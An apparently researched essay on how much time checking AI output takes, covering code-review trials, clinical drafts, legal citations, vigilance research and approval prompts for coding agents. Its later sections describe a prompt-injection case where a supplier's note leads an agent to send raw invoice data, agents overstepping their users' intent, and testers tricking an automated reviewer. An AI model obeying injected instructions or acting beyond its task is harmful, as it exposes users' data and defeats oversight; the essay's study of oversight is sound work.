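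It also leaves out the review that human work receives. In many offices a manager reads a colleague's report before it goes to a client, and reading a machine's report instead takes no extra time. Only checking beyond the usual amount is work added by using the machine.

### Code that passes its tests

A programmer can test code by running it, but code that passes automatic tests can still need fixing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined 15 code changes written by AI agents for its *Research Update* (2025) and found none that was ready to go into the project. Its researchers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix one, and 26 minutes where the change had passed the tests.

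In a larger comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed changes by several AI models. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, according to daily.dev's summary. Their reasons included poor code quality and damage to unrelated code. The tests covered only some of what the maintainers needed to check, and they had to read the code for the rest.

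METR also ran a randomised trial of how AI tools affect experienced developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each whether AI was allowed. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The trial used tools from February to June 2025, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

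The trial's recordings only partly support the claim, sometimes based on this result, that checking cancels the gain from AI. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and three-quarters of them said they read every line of AI-generated code. Yet reviewing and cleaning up AI output took only about 9% of developers' time when AI was allowed. Some of the time they spent testing and debugging, which Becker and colleagues counted separately, may also have gone to checking. The rest of the slowdown must come from other things, such as writing prompts, waiting, and attempts the developers later threw away.

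The developers' experience probably mattered more. AI slowed them down most on the kinds of task they knew best, although the trial was too small to establish this firmly. A developer who already knows the fix has little searching or thinking to do, so *G* and *J* are small and even a short check is a large share of the task. A newcomer to the project would take longer over the task and might not be able to check the answer at all.

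Lijo reanalysed the trial's public data and reproduced the 19% increase in time for the typical task. Total hours rose by more, 24%, because times varied more widely when AI was allowed. The tasks where AI was allowed happened to look harder beforehand, and without adjusting for that, the increase was 34%. A statistical method better suited to 16 people gives a range for the 19% figure that just includes zero. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

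METR (2026) reported different results from a second experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gain was larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the experiment missed work where they expected AI to help most. Some also ran several agents at once, which made their hours hard to record.

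A more recent estimate uses figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, but others at METR dispute this conclusion. The inference assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and somebody would have to check the code to confirm that.

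The gains also shrink between writing code and releasing it. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Autonomous agents raised the number of saved code changes by 180% but software releases by only 30%. Possible causes include review, testing, integration and limited demand for new releases. At Google, according to Bhati, the author of an average change spends about an hour on it between sending it for review and submitting it. Writing the change faster does not by itself shorten that hour.

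### Replies to patients

Checking a draft can save even less time when the message is short. At UC San Diego Health, an AI system drafted replies to patients' messages, and physicians could edit a draft or write their own reply. Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* that physicians with access to drafts spent about 22% more time reading. Their replies were about 18% longer, and the time they took to reply did not change.

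This is probably because a physician who knows the answer can type it in a few sentences, so *W* is small and the draft adds reading. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia et al., 2024) also found no time saving in a trial at Stanford, but clinicians there reported feeling less burdened. Neither study assigned clinicians to the drafts at random, so other differences could have affected the times. The results still suggest that the drafts would not have reduced the hours a hospital's physicians spent on the inbox, but might have left them less tired.

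### Legal citations

A lawyer can confirm in about a minute that a cited case exists. It takes longer to read the judgment, decide whether it supports the argument, and find out whether a later court has overruled it. To be sure that the brief has not missed a better case, the lawyer would have to do the research again.

Suppose a brief takes a lawyer ten hours to research and write, and relies on twenty cases that each take fifteen minutes to read. Checking an automated draft would require five hours of reading, so the draft could save the lawyer at most half the time, even if it were instant and had no errors.

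The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj named this difficulty in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025). Lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court, and AI systems can produce false statements without showing how they arrived at them. Yuvaraj argues that any gain in efficiency therefore brings a correspondingly greater need to check the output by hand, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible.

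The argument rests on lawyers' duties and on cases where lawyers failed to meet them, not on measured times. It is strongest for court filings, where almost every sentence depends on an authority, but "often negligible" is too strong even there. Lawyers have to read the cases they cite whether a machine or a junior colleague found them, so those five hours are part of the original ten. The lawyer in the example could still save the other five. Checking a routine letter about facts the lawyer already knows may take a minute or two.

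Some lawyers have skipped the check and so kept all the time that AI saved them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a claimant's lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find them. When the judge asked for copies, the claimant's lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had also made up, and the judge fined them $5,000. Looking up the case names in a legal database, the first and quickest step of the check, would have prevented this.

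Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI, which held more than 500 decisions by the end of 2025. Many involve people who represented themselves and may have had neither the training nor the database access to check a citation. The count cannot give an error rate, because it includes only inventions that somebody noticed, and nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI.

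In these cases, opposing lawyers and judges did the checking instead. *AI Debt* (2026) uses its title to mean the work of repairing AI output that somebody produced faster than they checked it, and notes that the person who creates this work is often not the one who has to do it. If a lawyer skips twenty searches of one minute each, the other side may spend hours searching, because an opponent who cannot find a case has to keep looking before concluding that it does not exist.

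### When output outgrows reading time

Even if each piece of work takes much less time to check than to do, checking can still take too long if the machine produces enough work. Anthropic's study of its own workforce, published in October 2026, gives an early example. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour a person worked (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). In the company's research organisations, agents worked 19 hours for every human hour, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

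With six hours of agent work for every hour an employee works, an employee who did nothing but check would have ten minutes for each agent hour. With 19, they would have just over three minutes. Agent hours are not equivalent to hours of human labour, however. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for each person, but added up the running time of every agent and the helper agents it started. Much of that time produces intermediate steps that nobody needs to read.

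The study's estimate of reading time is closer to what an owner needs to know. Non-technical staff would need about half the working week to read everything their agents produce. That covers only *r* in the formula above, so reopening sources or reconsidering a judgement would take more time, and staff also have other work to do. They are therefore unlikely to check everything thoroughly, although the estimate doesn't measure how much they actually read.

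Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the share of employees' interactive sessions with Claude spent setting up, directing and supervising agents rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. These figures count sessions, not hours, and include writing instructions as well as checking results. The study also found that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for a person. Anthropic concludes that human attention limits what agents can produce, though some of the waiting may have happened while employees were in meetings or had gone home.

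The extra output seems to have been worth having. Code changes per engineer rose about fivefold in six months, and the researchers found no difference between human and agent code on several measures of how much was later corrected or deleted. Those measures don't cover every aspect of quality. Engineers also chose whether to adopt agents, so those with the most ambitious projects may have adopted them first.

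All of this comes from one company, Anthropic, which sells the system it is studying. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier study that its engineers have early access to the newest tools and are unusually well placed to benefit from them. Its staff may also be better than most at spotting Claude's mistakes. A typical insurer or law firm probably has far fewer agent hours per employee, and each of those hours could need more or less checking.

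### Where step 2 holds

Step 2 of the argument says that a real check takes nearly as long as the task. This is true when the task is mostly reading and judgement and the checker has to repeat both to check the output, as with contested benefits claims and difficult diagnoses. It is also true of a summary if the checker hasn't read the original documents and needs to know whether the summary left out anything important.

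Checking takes much less time than doing for factored numbers, solved equations and rosters, because a quick test shows whether the answer is right. It also takes less time when writing took most of the time and the checker already knows the facts, like the police officer who sat through the interview. The GDPval tasks fall in between, since checking one takes about a quarter as long as doing it. Automated drafts could therefore save a lot of time on these tasks, but not if too few of the drafts are acceptable.

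Owners may be drawn towards the tasks where checking is hardest. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that Claude gives the largest productivity gains on complex work, which is also where it struggles most and most needs human oversight. Claude can put together a broad overview of research in minutes, but the Anthropic economist Peter McCrory notes in the article that the overview's value depends on the user's expertise in evaluating it. An owner who compares only the time taken to produce the overview will see the largest savings on tasks where a proper check would use up the most of the time saved.

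## Can a person watching a reliable machine catch its rare errors?

Watching a machine for signs of trouble takes much less time than checking its work carefully. Suppose the clerk in the insurance office glances at each of 1,000 claims for thirty seconds, and the program has decided ten of them wrongly. The clerk then sees a wrong decision about once every fifty minutes, after roughly a hundred correct ones.

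Psychologists have found three reasons why a person watching a reliable machine might miss its rare errors. People's attention falls during a long watch, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and those with other work to do stop looking at a machine that seems to be working.

### Attention during a long watch

In the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. Despite their training and motivation, they missed more signals the longer they watched their screens. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his clock test, a pointer moved round a dial in regular steps, and participants had to report an occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of such research for tank crews, reports that detections fell by about 10% in the first half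 hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

Fairly simple measures can reduce this decline. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of experiments, Mackworth could reduce or remove it with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a thirty-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline but took up about a tenth of the watcher's time.

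Researchers still disagree about what declines. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, a loss of "sensitivity" in signal detection theory. They may instead want stronger evidence before they report anything, a shift in "criterion." Or they may look away or daydream for a while. *The vigilance decrement* points out that spells of not looking reduce both correct reports and false alarms, so in the data they resemble a mixture of lower sensitivity and a shifted criterion.

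A double step in the clock test is over in a moment, but a claim stays on the clerk's screen until the clerk deals with it. The test's results therefore apply best to people who watch a machine live, such as the safety driver in the self-driving test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018. Even they have fewer errors to catch than the test's subjects, because experimenters often present about thirty signals an hour, while a reliable machine may go for days without an error.

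Breaks can only restore watchers to their starting performance. In several experiments, people monitoring 6 to 36 sources hardly got worse over several hours, but they missed many signals throughout.

### Why people miss rare errors

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed 30% and took less time to decide that a picture contained no tool. Some of these misses may have been hasty slips, because people in a later experiment caught their mistakes when they could correct their last answer.

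The effect may be much larger for even rarer targets. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used data from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like, which may explain part of the gap. Someone who supervises a reliable program has the same problem, since they have seen few of its errors.

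*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport screeners, showed about the same shift as novices. The average shift was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but this is probably an overestimate. Smaller studies found larger effects, which can happen when journals prefer striking results, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

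The shift was also larger in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. In tests with road hazards and with cancerous blood cells, rarity had no clear effect unless people received feedback. A clerk seldom learns whether an approval was right, so the laboratory results may overstate the effect of rarity on the clerk.

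Many remedies have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including showing searchers which parts of an image they have not looked at and making them wait before they answer. Planting extra targets works better. In one of the paper's experiments, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained a T. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added known targets and pointed them out after each answer. Spreading 50 of these added targets among 250 ordinary displays worked about as well as presenting them in one batch.

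Airport security already does something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags. An insurer could slip claims with known errors into the clerk's queue. But when Becker and colleagues had people search for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter was planted. So planting duplicate payments would probably not help the clerk notice that the program had misread a policy. The insurer needs planted errors that resemble the program's real ones, and if those are rare, it may not know what they look like.

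### Looking away from a machine that works

A person who supervises a machine often has other work to do. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) studied this with 40 people in a simple flight simulator. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer watched the gauges for faults. The computer missed some faults, which the participants had to catch themselves.

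*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a version with 24 people. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. The computer caught 14 of them at the high level of reliability and nine at the low level. When it missed a fault, a green light stayed on as if all was well, and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key. For some participants the computer stayed at one level throughout, and for the others it switched between the two every ten minutes.

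Participants whose computer kept switching between better and worse performance soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those whose computer never changed caught far fewer. When the computer stopped catching faults altogether in the last twenty minutes, the second group improved but still did worse than the first. Surprisingly, it made no significant difference whether the unchanging computer was the better or the worse one. The study shows that people look less at a machine that behaves consistently, but it provides little evidence about how much reliability itself matters. Few owners would call even the better computer reliable, since it missed one fault in eight.

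In the 1993 study, people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught faults very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. An owner could avoid much of the problem by giving the watcher nothing else to do. But the owner would then pay someone a full wage to watch one machine, and the watcher would still need breaks.

### Is a missed error proof of carelessness?

Parasuraman and colleagues called their finding complacency, which suggests that the person watching is to blame. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed fault does not prove complacency. A person with several things to watch cannot look at all of them at once, and it makes sense to look less often at a source that rarely needs attention. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss faults that come and go between looks. Moray and Inagaki argued that researchers should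 call a person complacent only if that person looks less often than the best strategy requires.

In the 1992 experiment, the computer at the high level of reliability missed two faults in ten minutes, and each was visible for up to ten seconds. A fault was therefore visible for at most 20 of the 600 seconds, so a glance at a random moment had at most a 1 in 30 chance of finding one. Looking is a waste of time if catching a fault is worth less than the effort of thirty glances. At the low level of reliability, where the computer missed seven faults, the threshold is about nine glances. For a machine that misses one such fault in ten hours, it is 3,600.

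Deming's all-or-none rule applies here too. If catching a fault is worth twenty glances, a sensible participant looks at the worse computer every ten seconds and ignores the better one. If it is worth fifty, they look at both every ten seconds. Parasuraman and colleagues told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel but also to supervise the computer. Their 1992 report does not mention how many glances catching a fault was worth, so nobody can say how often the participants should have looked.

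The evidence that reliable automation makes people complacent is mixed. Participants whose computer had constant reliability faced as many faults on average over the experiment as those whose computer's reliability kept switching, but they caught far fewer, so the average number of faults cannot explain the difference. However, people whose machine keeps changing have a good reason to check it more often, to find out how it is behaving now. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best strategy for a similar flight simulation and finds that it does not depend on the automation's reliability. In earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation fell further short of this strategy than others did, but they came closer to it over time, when growing complacency should have taken them further away.

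An experiment could separate the two explanations by penalizing participants for each look and each missed fault, and giving them time to learn how often faults occur. The researchers would hide the gauges until the participant pressed a key, so they could count every look and compare the total with the best strategy. Participants who looked too seldom would be complacent. Those who looked as often as they should and still missed faults would be unlucky, and those who looked straight at a fault without reporting it would have some other problem. As a further test, the researchers could raise the penalty for a missed fault halfway through, since people who weigh the penalties should then look more often.

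Training might help people who check a machine less often than they should. But if they already check as often as is worthwhile, given the effort of checking and the consequences of missing an error, the owner has to change one of these or accept the errors. Watchers weigh the consequences for themselves, so a clerk who loses nothing when the insurer wrongly refuses a claim may already be checking as often as is worthwhile for them.

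### Accepting a machine's advice

Complacency is a failure to look at a machine's output, while automation bias is a tendency to accept that output with too little scrutiny, even when looking at it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of both, concludes that they overlap and that attention plays a central part in each.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters an AI tool to help them judge 44 job applications. Recruiters with a better tool spent less time and effort on the applications, and judged them less accurately, than recruiters with a worse one. An employer who buys a better tool and keeps the same reviewers could therefore end up with worse decisions.

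Sele and Chugunova (2022), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, tested whether people correct a machine's mistakes when they have the power to. They asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to predict from short personal profiles how other people had done in a mathematics test. The students could get advice from a statistical model or from other people. Unknown to them, the two sources gave almost identical estimates. When they had to accept the advice without changing it, they chose the model 66% of the time. When they could adjust the advice, they chose the model 7 percentage points more often.

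The students changed the model's estimates less often than the almost identical human ones, which is a clear case of automation bias. Their changes made the predictions less accurate overall, although the loss was not statistically significant for the model's estimates. They adjusted estimates with large errors less often, and by smaller amounts, than estimates with small errors. This may be due more to lack of knowledge than to inattention, since a short profile gives little sign that an estimate is far off.

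epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 patient messages with replies drafted by AI. The researchers made sure that four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. For each of these four, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to correct the problem adequately. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

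More than a fifth of these drafts were faulty, so the errors were not as rare as Wolfe and colleagues' tools. The drafts may have been fluent enough to look finished, or the physicians may have taken less care because no real patient was waiting. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that, in practice, 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts they received. However, leaving a draft unused does not mean that a clinician found an error in it. The software also wrote drafts for messages that nobody answered, which gave the staff more to read.

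### When review makes a good system worse

A reviewer can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that human oversight can itself introduce errors and biases. This matters most when the system is reliable, because most of the answers a reviewer could change are already right.

Suppose the clerk corrects 70% of the program's wrong decisions but also overturns 2% of its right ones. If the program gets 100 of the 1,000 claims wrong, the clerk corrects 70 and wrongly overturns 18, which leaves 48 errors, about half as many as the program made. If the program gets only ten wrong, the clerk corrects seven and wrongly overturns about 20, which leaves about 23 errors, more than twice as many as the program made.

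In general, if the program is wrong on a share *q* of claims, and the clerk corrects a share *h* of the wrong decisions and spoils a share *f* of the right ones, review reduces the number of errors only if

*q* > *f*/(*h* + *f*).

Here the threshold is about 2.8%. A program and a clerk can therefore do worse together than the program alone, even if the clerk never gets tired or bored.

When errors are rare, a clerk who needs stronger evidence before objecting spoils fewer correct decisions. The reluctance that Caruso and colleagues found is therefore sensible if all mistakes are equally bad, but dangerous if a missed error does far more harm than a needless objection, as with a missed cancer or a bomb in a suitcase.

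Some reviewers try to check everything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches that gave them a reason to look at particular answers, such as reviewing borderline grades or concentrating on the system's known weaknesses, though the latter works only if somebody has already identified those weaknesses.

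### Losing the skill to supervise

As evidence for the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, Mitchell and colleagues cite research suggesting that people think less critically when they rely on AI. They describe experienced programmers who trust an AI agent to follow its plan and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. But people whose skills are intact may also take such shortcuts to save time. A better test is to take the machine away and see how well they work.

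Some of the strongest recent evidence that skill fades comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload may account for some of the fall. When the doctors used the AI, they still did the examination themselves. If that is enough to weaken a skill within months, only supervising a machine could weaken it further.

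Some evidence suggests that practising with AI can instead improve a skill. In a randomised experiment by Lira and colleagues (2025), people practised writing cover letters with or without an AI tool. A day later, with no tool, those who had practised with AI wrote better letters, although they had put less effort into practising. They had probably learned from the tool's good examples. But the experiment followed people learning a new skill over a day, so it doesn't show whether supervisors would keep an old one for years.

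Airline pilots have supervised autopilots for decades. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. Even those who rarely practised could still control the aircraft and read the instruments fairly well. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. These are the skills a supervisor needs most, and they held up better in pilots who stayed mentally involved while the automation was flying.

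Regular practice might preserve those skills, but it takes time. If the insurance clerk decided 5% of the claims by hand, this would take a little over eight hours for every 1,000 claims, the same time it would take to glance at all 1,000.

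## What do people do when an AI agent asks permission for every action?

An approval prompt seems to avoid the problem of drifting attention. The agent stops until a person answers, so nobody has to watch a screen for hours waiting for a rare error. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it originally asked the user before most actions that could change something. During 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default instead. According to Anthropic's usage data, many users had already stopped approving actions one by one.

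### What a prompt shows and what it leaves out

Anthropic's documentation gives the example of an agent asking to run a project's tests. The prompt shows a description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" Besides yes and no, the user can choose not to be asked again about commands of this kind. If they do, Claude Code saves a rule that also covers future sessions in the same project, so one choice can prevent many later prompts.

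Even a short command such as `npm test` may take time to judge. It runs whatever the project's files define as its tests, and the agent may have edited those files a few minutes earlier, so the user has to open them to know what the command will do.

Sometimes the permission prompt contains no clue that anything is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so only someone who traces the file back to its source can see the problem.

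Hossain and colleagues tested how much information people need to catch unsafe requests. They gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and showed each volunteer one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
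| The user's instructions and the full history as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People who saw the full history took more than twice as long as those who saw a short description, and still approved almost a third of the unsafe requests. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but with 20 people per version, the difference could be due to chance.

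Figures from Codex, OpenAI's competing agent, give an idea of how much work careful approval would take. Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer where it can act freely, and needs permission only to reach outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 would have interrupted a person for approval, and an automated reviewer refused seven.

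A person who spent 38.6 seconds on each of the 720 requests would need 7.7 hours to judge them all. If the seven refused actions were the only dangerous ones, and the person missed a third of them as the volunteers did, they would spend about 98 minutes checking for each dangerous action they stopped. This could be well worth it, since losing a customer database is far worse than losing 98 minutes. But the user would spend nearly a whole working day on prompts, and the agent would be idle the whole time.

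### How users stopped approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. The study, published in February, covered people who had signed up since 19 September, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Casual users and those who gave up on the product could not be in that group, so some of the rise may come from differences between people rather than individuals changing their habits.

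Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It introduced auto mode, in which a classifier (an AI model) allows or blocks proposed actions in place of the user. The agent can read files and make edits inside the project without a check, because the user can review and undo edits through version control. The classifier judges most of the remaining actions. After it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to step in.

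By August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They started 25% of interactive sessions with the prompts switched off. Nearly half of the active users of the terminal version had written rules to let certain commands run without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow any Python program, which can do almost anything on the computer.

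Evidence from outside Anthropic supports this. UpGuard, a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub, and found that developers had given the agent extensive rights to download material and to read, write and delete files without asking. People who publish their settings may be less careful than most, but Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of Codex users allowed every command that began with "python".

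Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans from 14 August. According to its documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code start in auto mode by default in later versions. Users who want to approve each action now have to change the setting.

### Does a 97% approval rate mean that nobody is reading?

Careful review would also produce a high approval rate if nearly all requests were safe. If one request in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer examines every request it receives and approves about 99%, which is a larger share than Claude Code's users approve. Some of the users' refusals probably have nothing to do with danger, because people also reject commands that are harmless but unhelpful.

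Anthropic contrasts the 3% of permission requests that Claude Code users reject with the 39% of plans they reject. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before a large task, and users evidently read these plans. But they also have more to object to in a plan, which may solve the wrong problem or take an approach they dislike, whereas a request to run the tests is rarely objectionable. The contrast is therefore weak evidence that people approve commands without reading them. Stronger evidence requires showing users a command that researchers know is dangerous.

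### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 testers it hired through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect on the computer.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that it allowed. Adding the testers' review to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

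The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the evidence that attention falls during repetitive work, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. But even early in a session, the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can explain only a small part of the result, and shorter sessions or more breaks would not have prevented most of these errors.

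The testers also had little reason to read closely, because they were working in an environment built for the study and had no projects of their own to lose. Programmers who could lose a week's work have more reason to look, so 13.6% is probably too low for them. But dangerous commands in real work may be harder to recognise than the ones in the study.

Some evidence suggests that people catch more in their own work. For an earlier test of the classifier, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic had a record of some of these because an employee had refused the action. The classifier missed 17% of them, and Anthropic warned that the classifier was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

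People also did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance, went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven actions and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

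Yan's participants had no other work to do, and the prompts described each action in plain language. They should have stopped more than a third of the actions. Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding task and encountered one bad command among many ordinary ones. People miss more errors when errors are rare and when they have other work to do. This may explain much of the gap between the two studies' results, but the studies differ in too many other ways to tell how much.

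### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety system had flagged these sessions for review, and they came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for.

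The comparison doesn't show whether auto mode prevented harm, partly because it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 60 of which cause serious harm. If the safety system flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,500 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, then harmful sessions make up 6% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged automatic ones, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. Anthropic could remove this ambiguity by publishing the share of all sessions in each mode that were harmful.

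Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because they were doing delicate work, where a mistake would do more damage. In other manual sessions, the harmful command may have run without a prompt because one of the user's own broad rules allowed it. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, so part of its advantage could come from that rather than from the classifier's judgement. Randomly assigning users to a mode would control for differences in their work, and recording which harmful commands triggered a prompt would show which ones users had been asked to approve.

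Anthropic sells access to Claude and gains when people leave agents running for longer, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It advertises that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes than others, though these customers chose the mode themselves. Anthropic's interest is a reason to want an outside replication of its safety figures, though it doesn't make them wrong. OpenAI's agreement is weaker evidence than it might be, because OpenAI sells a similar product. Both companies also publish limits on their claims. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and Trębacz and colleagues report that testers could trick OpenAI's automated reviewer into approving commands.

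### Did supervision move or disappear?

People who stop approving each action may still watch the agent and step in when it goes wrong. In Anthropic's February data, new users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise Claude, but in a different way.

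This is plausible, but the rise in interruptions overstates how many errors people catch. Someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone.

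Interrupting an agent also protects against fewer kinds of error than approving each action beforehand. A programmer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong part of a program can stop it after two minutes and lose little. But if the agent deletes a shared folder in under a second, the programmer can only find out afterwards.

Part of the decline in supervision may be harmless, because an agent that fails less often needs less correction. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

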